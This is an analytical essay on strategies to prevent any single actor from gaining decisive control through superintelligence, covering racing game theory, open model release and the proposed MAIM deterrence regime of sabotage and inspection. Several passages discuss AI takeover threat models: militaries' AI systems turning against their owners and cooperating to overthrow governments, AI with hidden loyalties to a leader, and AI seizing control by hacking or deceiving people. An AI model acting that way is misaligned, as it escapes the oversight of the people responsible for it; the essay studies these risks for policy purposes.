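In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposed a network of independent, non-profit laboratories instead of one central laboratory. They would cooperate on safe AI and on defences against dangerous systems. If a government captured one, or if its researchers lost control of their AI, the others could still respond. With only one laboratory, a single failure might be enough to cause a disaster.

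Katzke and Futerman expect that extreme security against spies would require a government to centralise its AI work, which would leave the project more exposed to a single military strike. Constant surveillance could also drive away some of the best researchers. Secrecy might fail anyway, as it did when information from the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.

Having several laboratories is safer than having one only if the others can contain a laboratory that fails. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. If any one of them could contain the damage from the other two, disaster would require all three to fail, a 0.1 per cent chance. If a single failure could not be contained, the chance of disaster would be about 27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a lone laboratory. Bostrom's fear that one careless actor could destroy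 civilisation corresponds to the second case.

The laboratories' failures may not be independent either. Cotra expects developers to train their systems in broadly similar ways, so the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries could both turn against their owners, and might even cooperate to overthrow both governments. Bengio's network would therefore need laboratories with different methods as well as different locations. The network does avoid one problem with ordinary competition, since laboratories that share a purpose have little reason to cut corners to beat each other.

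### An attempt that invites attack

Anyone who wants to race for decisive control must believe that winning would secure it, and usually believes that rival governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs for the sake of argument and reason that if American superintelligence could cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, Chinese leaders should see the project as a threat to their country's survival. They would have to stop it before it succeeded, because they could not do so afterwards. A cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres might seem less dangerous to them than permanent submission. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

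Better security would not necessarily help. If China could steal American research, the United States would lose its lead. If China could not, it would have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons it might not attack. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing for it. The United States might hide its project, but the data centres, electricity use and movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win, but that would mean a race so close that neither country had time for extra safety work.

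They also argue that AI is most likely to give one actor a decisive advantage when it is hardest to control. An AI that could defeat every other army could presumably defeat its owner's army too. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene. A sudden leap in capability could leave them behind, but it would also give developers very little time to check whether their safety methods still worked.

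If both countries accept this reasoning, each might prefer to hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. The table compares their payoffs with two sets from *Against racing to AGI*, a standard prisoner's dilemma and a revision that allows for the dangers of racing and doubts that the prize is decisive. The numbers are only illustrative, and *Against racing to AGI* states that their order matters, not their size.

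| Payoff to one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Revised by *Against racing to AGI* | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a country's rival holds back with probability *p*. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, so the country would need only a little trust in its rival.

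The revised payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* support restraint much less strongly. Racing and holding back are equally good against a rival that holds back, but racing is better against a rival that races. A country that is at all unsure whether its rival will hold back should therefore race, unless racing provokes the rival into racing too, as the paper argues it can. If racing made the rival certain to race, racing would be worth 1 and holding back would be worth 3*p*, where *p* is the chance that the rival also holds back. Restraint would then be better if *p* were more than one in three. The paper leaves open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

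### Does a bigger prize make racing less attractive?

A more valuable prize does not discourage racing by itself. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that can either race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, so *W* measures how decisive the prize is. Disaster costs both countries *C*. If the rival pauses, a country does best to pause too when

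*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

Here *P* is the rival's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, and *s* is the chance that a racing winner avoids disaster, which the model sets at 0.85. *B*, the advantage a country gains by racing while the other pauses, equals (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. The formula gives the following thresholds for two evenly matched countries with σ at 0.1. The bottom row comes from a similar formula for a country whose rival is racing.

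| How bad disaster must be for a country to pause | Winner takes all (*W* = 1) | Smaller prize (*W* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| If the rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| If the rival races | 8.9 | 5.9 |

In a winner-takes-all race, a disaster would thus have to be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good before either country would join a pause. With the smaller prize, 0.8 times would be enough. Belief in a decisive prize makes racing less attractive only if it also makes people expect a worse disaster or a greater chance of one. Katzke and Futerman think it should, because a decisive prize gives rivals a reason to attack and implies AI that is harder to control. The model by Roussel and colleagues, which has not yet been peer-reviewed, includes loss of control but not attacks by the country that is behind.

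Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a rational government would race. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so building superintelligence looks safer than abstaining. Katzke and Futerman have therefore shown that racing is much more dangerous than its supporters tend to admit, but not that it must be irrational.

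The danger of attack is also hard to estimate. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. Even leaders who took it seriously might hesitate to start a war with a nuclear power over research that looked harmless, especially if they were unsure an attack would work. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because so many advanced chips are made there.

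Supporters of a single holder can cite Aschenbrenner's distrust of treaties. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes him calling the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". His pessimism would be more persuasive if China were already trying as hard as it could to build superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues conclude that it does not yet appear to be doing so. An openly declared American bid for dominance might prompt China to start.

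### Balance abroad and tyranny at home

Even if no state could dominate the others, a small group could still dominate its own state. The United States and China could have equally powerful AI and deter each other from attacking, while the leaders of both used it to replace soldiers, officials and police who might have disobeyed them. Nuclear deterrence did not protect Soviet citizens from their own government, and deterrence between states would do little to help a court enforce a ruling against a president.

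Conversely, one country might gain decisive control over the rest of the world while its legislature, courts and companies continued to limit each other. Its citizens would be freer than foreigners, who would have no vote on how it treated them. Someone mainly afraid of a coup might tolerate this outcome, but people who object to domination by any state would still reject it.

These two dangers have different remedies. Threats between states could stop a foreign bid for dominance, but they would do nothing about AI that secretly obeys a president or chief executive. Cotra's requirements for companies could help with that problem, but they would not prevent one country from getting far ahead. Efforts to prevent the two dangers can also conflict. A government that fears foreign spies will want to limit how many people can examine its most advanced AI, but a hidden loyalty is easier to find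 if courts, legislators and independent experts can examine the AI.

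## The case for open access as a check on control

Supporters of open access want advanced AI to be so widely available that nobody could use it to dominate everyone else. They also want outsiders to be able to examine it for hidden loyalties.

### How release could stop a bid for control

When a developer puts a model's weights on the internet, universities, companies, governments and hobbyists can download them, and there may soon be copies on thousands of machines in many countries. Anyone with a copy can keep running and altering the model, even if the developer changes its mind or a government takes over the developer.

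Under open access, if a would-be dominator used AI to search for flaws in other countries' power grids and banks, the engineers who run those systems could search for the same flaws with a similar model and repair them. In propaganda, weapons design and scientific research, the dominator would also face opponents with AI of about the same quality. AI might then give the dominator only an ordinary advantage, rather than the overwhelming one it would have given against people without AI.

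Each part of this argument can fail. The released model might be much worse than the dominator's private model, its users might have too little compute to run many copies, or attack might be so much easier than defence that equal tools don't help the defender. The dominator also has no reason to publish its own best model, so the argument depends on someone else having a model that is nearly as good and being willing to release it.

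### Four kinds of openness

"Openness" in AI can mean openness about several things, including source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals (Bostrom, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, 2017). In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. For people who hope to resist a dominant actor, it matters most whether that actor could take away their access to the AI.

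| Kind of openness | What outsiders get | What a dominant actor could cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Knowledge of how to build a system | Its own future papers, but not what people have already read |
| Open weights | A working model to run and alter | Its own future releases and perhaps the supply of chips, but not existing copies |
| Cheap access through a provider | Use of a model on the provider's computers | Everything, immediately, if it controls the provider |
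| Shared public compute | Time on publicly owned computers | New chips and repairs, or the computers themselves if it controls the owner |

Cheap access through a provider probably reaches the most people but protects them least, because the provider can raise its price, refuse a customer or quietly supply a worse model. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives an example in his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic had a policy that could silently make its product's answers worse for users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. The company reversed course after researchers criticised the policy, but the decision was Anthropic's to make.

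A public body is more secure if it owns its computers, but even then the chips can be made to require outside permission. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests this as an emergency brake in *d/acc* (2025). If legal liability proved too weak to keep AI safe, he would want a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, signed a permission every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could keep only their own data centres running, as the issuers could if each machine had a separate permission.

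Published research and open weights remain available after access is cut off, but they go out of date. If AI research sped up tenfold, as in the example by Hendrycks and colleagues, a year-old model would be as outdated as a ten-year-old model at the old pace. Open weights can therefore check a leader's control only if someone keeps releasing new ones.

### OpenAI's original answer

OpenAI's founders feared that Google would control advanced AI. Their first public response, in December 2015, was that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", as MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) reported. Musk argued that if everyone had AI powers, no person or small group could have an AI superpower. When an interviewer asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that most people are good and that many AIs would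 work to stop the occasional bad actor. He thought one AI vastly more powerful than the rest would be much more dangerous, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

Decent people contain most criminals, usually by relying on a police force stronger than any criminal. If everyone had equally powerful AI, the decent majority would need some way to combine their systems.

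Musk also argued in Altman's *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (2016) that a uniquely powerful AI would be dangerous even if its original owner were trustworthy, because a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency might steal it. Publishing the AI would let a dictator have it without having to steal it, but others would have it too.

The founders also saw openness as a way to recruit. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. Sutskever, in a message that Willison (2024) reproduces, called sharing everything the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly the medium term. But he expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, and thought it could share the benefits without sharing the science. An organisation that follows this plan stops publishing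 at about the time its research could help others resist it.

### The careless developer

Less than a week after the announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander published an objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagines a group in 1920 that fears one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, because uranium is scarce. Its physicists discover a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, but a small mistake in building one would destroy a hemisphere. The group sends instructions to every household. This prevents any country from monopolising the bomb, but within a week the bombs have destroyed both hemispheres.

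Alexander then describes a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his work and stops to test it, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on. Openness would let the most careless developer decide how soon an AI is switched on. People would also gain no power from having their own copies of an AI that nobody could control.

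Alexander also doubts that openness is needed to prevent a monopoly. If AI improves slowly, he expects a government to notice and break up a company that has become, say, a quarter as powerful as the government itself. If AI goes from a cow's intelligence to far beyond a human's in a month, people would have no time to use their copies of it. He grants that OpenAI's strategy makes most sense when progress is slow and control is easy, but he thinks the danger it prevents in that case is too small to justify the risk.

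The argument about slow progress holds only if the government can be trusted. Someone who fears a coup by a president, or by a company whose AI already runs the army, will want other people to have capable AI too. As for fast progress, AI has improved through many models in the decade since Alexander wrote, and it has not jumped from cow-level to superhuman intelligence in a month. An intelligence recursion could still be fast enough for his objection to apply.

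The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied directly in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects, and he answered the point about a sudden leap by arguing that the first human-level AI would require large-scale computing. If he is right, a careless hobbyist with Dr. Good's plans could not simply switch the AI on, but could not use the plans to resist a dominant state either. Sutskever worried about someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware, and published research would be most useful to that person.

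### Meta's reasons to release

In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, arguing for the release of powerful models. He wrote that developers want models that no supplier can change or take away, and that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. Meta's business does not rely on selling access to models, so it loses less by giving them away. He also wanted to keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He argued that keeping models closed would not reliably keep them from China, because spies could steal them.

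On misuse, Zuckerberg argued that if everyone has similar models, large institutions will be able to stop small bad actors because they have more compute. This is a reasonable answer to fears about criminals, but it doesn't address the risk of a single actor gaining decisive control. If the largest institution is the one seeking control, its extra compute gives it an advantage over everyone else.

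Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more concerned with knowledge and culture. In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he predicted that AI assistants would mediate everything people do online. He wanted many different assistants for the same reason a country needs a diverse press, and he considered control by a few companies the biggest danger from AI. If one AI tried to manipulate people, he argued, it would have to get past their own assistants, which would be just as capable. He also expected AI to approach human intelligence gradually, so he was less worried than Alexander about a sudden leap.

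According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), doubters thought Meta had embraced openness because it was late to AI and wanted to open up the field. That motive would not make Zuckerberg's argument wrong. A company that is behind can have good commercial reasons to release a strong model, and this helps people who want a check on the leader. Those reasons may disappear if the company catches up.

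A company can also stop releasing its models openly because it fears its own technology. By July 2025, Zuckerberg was citing the risks of superintelligence as a reason for Meta to be careful about what it released (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). Developers will probably be most reluctant to release the models that would be most useful against an actor seeking control, because those models could also do the most harm. An open-access policy that depends on a few executives is a weak safeguard against other executives gaining control.

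### Smaller leads and closer races

Bostrom's paper separates the control problem, how to make AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, how to ensure that whoever has it uses it for the common good. Openness may help with the political problem but make the control problem harder. If everyone has the same algorithms, differences in performance come mainly from compute and data. More developers can then work close to the leading edge, and a small group is less likely to monopolise the benefits.

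The leader also loses the option of pausing for safety work, which was Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting a long lead. In Bostrom's example, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and a developer with a small lead could not use the safe one without losing that lead. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. If each of 20 teams had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 64 per cent.

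*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* applies this objection to OpenAI, which set out to protect the world from a DeepMind monopoly and became a close competitor of DeepMind. OpenAI's published results could help create more competitors, perhaps ones less interested in safety.

Openness might still make a race friendlier. Bostrom suggests that developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. But in the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where teams know one another's capabilities, halving the lead could halve the care the leader takes, unless the enmity between the teams also halved. Developers would also have to believe the promise to share, and Bostrom points out that a project can start open and close later, when secrecy matters more, and that a policy it can reverse is not a credible commitment.

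Openness could even help a small group take control. Suppose the world has enough compute for superintelligence and lacks only one idea. One large project has 1,000 researchers, and a hundred small ones have 10 each. If all the projects share their earlier discoveries, and each one's chance of finding the last idea is proportional to its staff, the small projects have a combined 50 per cent chance of finding it first. If each project must make every discovery alone, size matters more. For illustration, if a project's chance is proportional to the square of its staff, the small projects' combined chance falls to about 1 per cent. Bostrom therefore thinks openness favours existing powers if hardware is the bottleneck, but may favour a small, unknown group if ideas are.

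He has fewer doubts about other kinds of openness. Developers can share safety techniques without publishing everything needed to build a stronger AI. They can also explain their goals and let outsiders examine their plans. He suspects that outside experts are especially useful for safety, because developers can more easily deceive themselves about whether an AI is safe than about what it can do.

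### Spreading defences first

Buterin thinks distributing every technology as widely as possible is not enough. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*, he first argued for favouring defensive technology in a 2023 essay that partly responded to the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress. His name for the approach, d/acc, combines "decentralized", "democratic", "differential" and "defensive" with "acceleration".

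*d/acc* argues that if attack is easier than defence, spreading technology might prevent dictatorship by one feared group but would expose everyone to catastrophe. Someone could then offer protection and use it to take permanent control, so open access could lead to the outcome it was meant to prevent.

Buterin therefore wants to spread tools that protect people much more than they help attackers, such as air filters, which nobody can use to do much harm. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which pocket testers detect the virus in the air and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. Most people wear a mask when the tester beeps, and the disease dies out within two months. He would like similar progress in computer security and in protection against manipulation, because an AI might try to take over by hacking computers, releasing a plague or deceiving people.

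This rule is harder to apply to a general AI model, since a model that finds security flaws can help someone repair or exploit them. Buterin's principle is clearer about what people should build with AI than about which weights a developer should release. He also takes seriously the objection that superintelligence could arrive within several years, before most of the defences are ready. Liability and the chip permissions would only buy time, because he expects a laptop to be able to do what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier.

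Buterin is also wary of Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win a decisive advantage and then force China to accept limits on AI. He supports open access, but if the world has to limit AI, he would rather everyone agree to the same limits.

### A public research commons

Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and he does not want openness at all costs. But he objects to what he calls a "permissioned frontier", in which a few private companies decide who may work on the best systems. He proposes a research commons in which scientists from many institutions would share leading models and enough compute to do frontier research. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it.

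Konwinski's main precedent is the internet. Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that allowed different networks to communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. Whole industries grew on a system that no company owned. But a protocol costs almost nothing to copy, while training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars by Konwinski's own estimate. Open protocols also did not stop a few companies from dominating search and social media.

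Konwinski concedes that the commons would not match the budgets of the largest laboratories, though he hopes that having less money would lead researchers to ideas the companies had overlooked. The commons would do little to check a company or state that already had decisive control. It could be more useful before then, by training experts who do not depend on the leading companies and giving them powerful models to study. Those experts might find dangerous flaws that a company had missed, and they could advise courts and legislatures. They would still need protection from their funders, because a government seeking control of AI could cut off the commons' money and compute.

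## The case for deterrence through the threat of sabotage

Governments already spy on rivals' weapons programmes and interfere with them. Supporters of deterrence expect any capable government to sabotage a foreign AI project that might end its independence. If every government expects this, none has much reason to start such a project. This approach would rely on what governments already do, whereas open access works only if developers give away models they could profitably keep.

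Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 and revised in April.

### Why a rival would fear both success and failure

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of it or not. For example, Chinese spies might learn that an American laboratory is about to hand all its research to thousands of AI systems. If the Americans kept control of what these systems built, they might soon have weapons that China could not resist. If they lost control, the AI could endanger everyone, including China.

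Better safety research in America would not reassure China much. If it cut the chance of America losing control of a superintelligence from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, the chance that China would face a superintelligence obedient to America would rise from 50 per cent to 90 per cent. America could promise to use its AI peacefully, but Hendrycks and Khoja doubt in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the promise would reassure Russia, for example. Even America's allies, who have less reason to fear domination, would be in danger if an American laboratory lost control of its AI.

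China would therefore try to disable the project early, because waiting might leave it helpless. American leaders can foresee this, so they would do better not to pay for an enormous project that they expect China to ruin. Chinese leaders would reach the same conclusion about a project of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence could work without a treaty, as long as governments recognise the situation they are in.

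Katzke and Futerman also expect a bid for dominance to provoke an attack, and they see this as a reason for the United States not to race. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and want to use the threat of attack to deter such bids.

The threat has to be believable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it already is, because leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Critics doubt that rivals would notice a bid for decisive control in time or could be sure of stopping it.

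### The alternatives they reject

Under a hands-off policy, governments would place no requirements on AI companies. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, its supporters oppose compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities, would sell advanced chips to anyone who could pay, and want American developers to keep releasing model weights. They expect AI to help defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues do not consider this a credible policy for national security, since terrorists and hostile states could also get the chips and models.

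Under a voluntary moratorium, the major powers would stop developing AI, either immediately or when tests revealed a dangerous ability such as hacking. But armed forces want AI that can hack, so a government might treat an alarming test result as good news. Without a way to check compliance, each side would also suspect the other of carrying on in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues don't object to stopping itself, but they expect states to break any agreement to stop unless somebody can detect violations and is prepared to use force.

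Their main example of a monopoly strategy is the "Manhattan Project" that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended. They picture it as a compound in the American desert, filled with chips and top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese citizens. Satellites could see the compound and missiles could reach it. They think China would act before the project succeeded rather than wait to take orders from whoever ran it. The Commission's own recommendation was less extreme, since it sought a lead rather than a monopoly.

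Hendrycks and colleagues call their plan the Multipolar Strategy because more than one power would remain able to resist the others. Besides deterrence, it includes nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states) and competitiveness (each country strengthening its own economy and armed forces). TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* recommends that the United States design and manufacture more chips domestically, since Chinese competition could erode the West's advantage.

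Competitiveness and deterrence are conflicting goals. A country may try to stay ahead, but it must not get so far ahead that its rivals feel they have to act. Its leaders would have to guess where that point was, while under pressure at home to move closer to it.

### From spying to open conflict

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange a state's possible responses on an escalation ladder, from acts a rival might never notice to acts that could start a war.

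Espionage comes first, because a government needs to know what its rival is building and how far the work has progressed. Good intelligence also gives it a reason to leave harmless projects alone. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little encouragement, since spying on a rival's technology is part of their job even when much less is at stake.

A government that found a threatening project could next try covert sabotage, perhaps with an insider's help. It would aim to make the project fail or fall behind without revealing the interference. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Covert sabotage is less likely than an open attack to provoke retaliation, because the developers may blame their own mistakes. But it may not deter anyone for the same reason, since developers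 who think they made an ordinary error will probably try again.

An overt cyberattack would delay the project and warn its owners, who could not mistake it for an accident. But it would also put their government under pressure to respond, especially if the public found out.

If cyberattacks failed, some leaders might consider a physical attack on a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues present this as a last resort and think it would probably be unnecessary. The final step is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI. At this point deterrence by denial becomes deterrence by punishment, because the rival stands to lose much more than its project.

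Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks. They hope the threat will make attacks unnecessary, as nuclear deterrence is supposed to do. But the threat works only if governments are prepared to carry it out, so even a successful standoff would require them to plan for sabotage and keep the means ready.

### What would keep the standoff stable

Suppose the power fails at a large American data centre and investigators trace the failure to China. The president might see a limited attempt to stop one AI project, or the first move in a war. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain the escalation ladder to each other beforehand, so that each knows what the other is prepared to do and can recognise a limited act when it happens. They also want states to improve their ability to carry out cyberattacks, because a leader who felt compelled to stop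 a project might otherwise have only missiles to use.

A strike on a data centre in a city could kill many civilians and make retaliation almost certain. Countries should therefore build their largest data centres in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. This would limit the harm from an attack, but it would also make an attack easier to order. For supporters of deterrence, that is partly an advantage, because a threat to strike a remote data centre is more believable than a threat to strike one in a city.

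Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to agree not to harden their AI projects against theft, cyberattack or physical attack, much as the ABM Treaty stopped the superpowers from building nationwide missile defences. A government might harden its data centres only to keep out thieves, but its rivals could suspect that it was preparing a bid for dominance and attack while they still could. *Against racing to AGI* supports this concern, warning that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

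Leaving projects open to sabotage makes nonproliferation, another part of the strategy, harder. Nonproliferation requires security good enough to stop a terrorist group from stealing a dangerous model, while deterrence requires that a great power can still disrupt the project. Security that stops terrorists but not a great power might meet both requirements. That balance would be hard to maintain for long, because AI may give small groups hacking abilities that only major governments have now.

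Rivals also need to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary business. Data centres run chatbots and office software as well as AI research, and a frightened government that could not tell these uses apart might sabotage all the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give governments leverage to demand inspections, because a country that refused would risk losing its data centres to a misunderstanding. They compare these inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding military preparations.

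Inspectors might see commercial or military secrets, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do some of the inspection. An AI would examine the code and commands at a data centre and report only whether the owners were keeping to the agreed limits. They admit that this is speculative. Both governments would need to be confident that the AI was honest, and neither would be likely to accept a model built by the other unless its own experts could examine it thoroughly.

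All these measures assume that the people in charge care about survival and can be persuaded to wait. That may not be true of an extremist group, and other states might struggle to find its computers. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to stop smugglers from supplying such groups with large numbers of advanced chips. They regard this as part of deterrence as well as a defence against terrorism.

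### The conflict with open access

Hendrycks and colleagues want only a few responsible states to have the most dangerous AI capabilities, and they would not let developers publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Supporters of open access, by contrast, want powerful AI in as many hands as possible.

Open release would also undermine the threat of sabotage. A state can threaten a large data centre, but it cannot destroy every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. And it is harder to reach an understanding among many powers than between two. If each pair of governments needed its own agreement about red lines, ten governments would need 45 agreements.

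Publishing a model could make sabotage less likely. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's critique of MAIM, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Khoja argued that a country's security depends on the gap between its AI and its rival's, not on how capable either one is. If both governments were confident that the gap would stay small, they would have less reason for sabotage. He suggested that stealing a rival's weights is arguably a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap. By the same logic, a leading country that published its best model would reassure its rivals without anyone having to steal it. But the reassurance would last only until that country built a better model, and terrorists could also download the published one.

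### What is already true and what states should preserve

Wildeford and Delaney could not tell whether Hendrycks and colleagues were predicting how states will behave or recommending how they should. Khoja, who works with Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety, agreed that the paper could have been clearer, and separated the two claims.

Khoja's descriptive claim is that powerful states can already monitor and cripple AI projects, because these projects need enormous amounts of compute in a few places. States also have a reason to do so if a rival is getting far ahead or seems likely to lose control of its AI. He thinks every current large-scale project would be open to severe disruption as it approached superintelligence.

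He argues that states should keep projects vulnerable to sabotage even if the technology changes. Future developers might need less compute, for example, or be able to spread it over many small sites. Governments that valued the standoff could agree to keep compute in large data centres anyway, and to disclose how much they had, where it was and what it was doing. A state could impose some conditions by itself, for instance by threatening to sabotage a rival's underground data centre, but others would need the rival's consent.

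The descriptive claim makes MAIM sound easier than it is. If AI projects were always going to be vulnerable, the standoff would last without any effort from states. If the vulnerability is temporary, maintaining the standoff will require governments to give up protection they could otherwise have, and the leading country will have to give up the most. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States would be accepting the present balance of power and giving up a chance to make the world more liberal and democratic. People who oppose any single actor having decisive control would consider that sacrifice worthwhile, but an American president might not.

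The United States could also reject MAIM and instead harden its AI projects, hide its progress and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, who describe this alternative, call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm understandings about red lines and escalation. Khoja concedes that a threat of all-out retaliation is a plausible way around MAIM. He calls it "effective hardening", because it protects a data centre by making rivals afraid to sabotage it, but he thinks it would be destabilising.

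MAIM could therefore describe the world accurately today and still fail as a policy. It will last only if the strongest country would rather stay as vulnerable as everyone else than take a risk to escape that vulnerability.

### Gaining time for verification

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja answered several critics and made a more modest case for the strategy. Their essay appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and the Center for AI Safety funds.

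Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics have relied too heavily on the comparison with nuclear weapons. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it would stop a dangerous project before the project produced anything to use in an attack. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if the victim wouldn't know who was responsible. MAIM also doesn't have to last as long as nuclear deterrence has. They hope it will hold off superintelligence, and the conflict it could cause, for "some years" while states develop better ways to check on each other.

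Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, and his colleagues object that even a credible threat might not deter anyone. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose, for illustration, that decisive control is worth 100 times the cost of seeking it. If sabotage destroys only the project, an attempt is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 1 per cent. If failure also brings other losses worth 20 times the cost of the project, the chance has to be above 17.5 per cent. Sabotage that destroyed only the project would therefore have to work almost every time to deter a government that valued decisive control so highly and did not worry about losing control of the AI. The possibility of wider hostilities strengthens the threat, but also makes a failed threat much more dangerous.

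Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if a rival went ahead. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. It might choose a safer method if others reserved their most serious threats for intelligence recursion. And if it ignored every warning and hardened its data centres, other states would know that it was seeking dominance and could justify stronger action. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any government would persist if it expected all this. The first two effects would slow a determined rival or make it less dangerous. From the third, other states would mostly learn that deterrence had failed, when their remaining options were worse.

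Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. With or without a theory of deterrence, a government might have poor information about a rival's progress and attack too early. This is a fair point, but MAIM could make such attacks more likely. They want governments to regard a bid for superintelligence as a grave provocation and sabotage as legitimate self-defence. A leader who accepted both ideas might be quicker to act on bad intelligence than one who still thought of AI research as normal business.

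Their main red line is intelligence recursion, which they expect to take months or years to produce superintelligence, giving rivals time to act. If it took much less time, states would need an earlier red line and better monitoring. "AGI" would not work as a red line because governments could argue endlessly about whether a system qualified.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not think the line has to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. Laws also require people to act "reasonably" without listing every unreasonable act. But courts can settle disagreements about what such words mean, while two rival governments would have to negotiate or see how the other reacted. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state may sometimes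 learn from an early, limited act of sabotage that it has gone too far.

Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) want inspections to replace some of the spying and threats over time. A country is unlikely to trust a rival's promise to stop developing AI, but it might accept an agreement if it could detect cheating and disable the project responsible. The threat of sabotage would first push governments to negotiate and then help enforce the agreement. *Against racing to AGI* cites another benefit of MAIM, that it would slow both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to get ahead partly by slowing its opponent.

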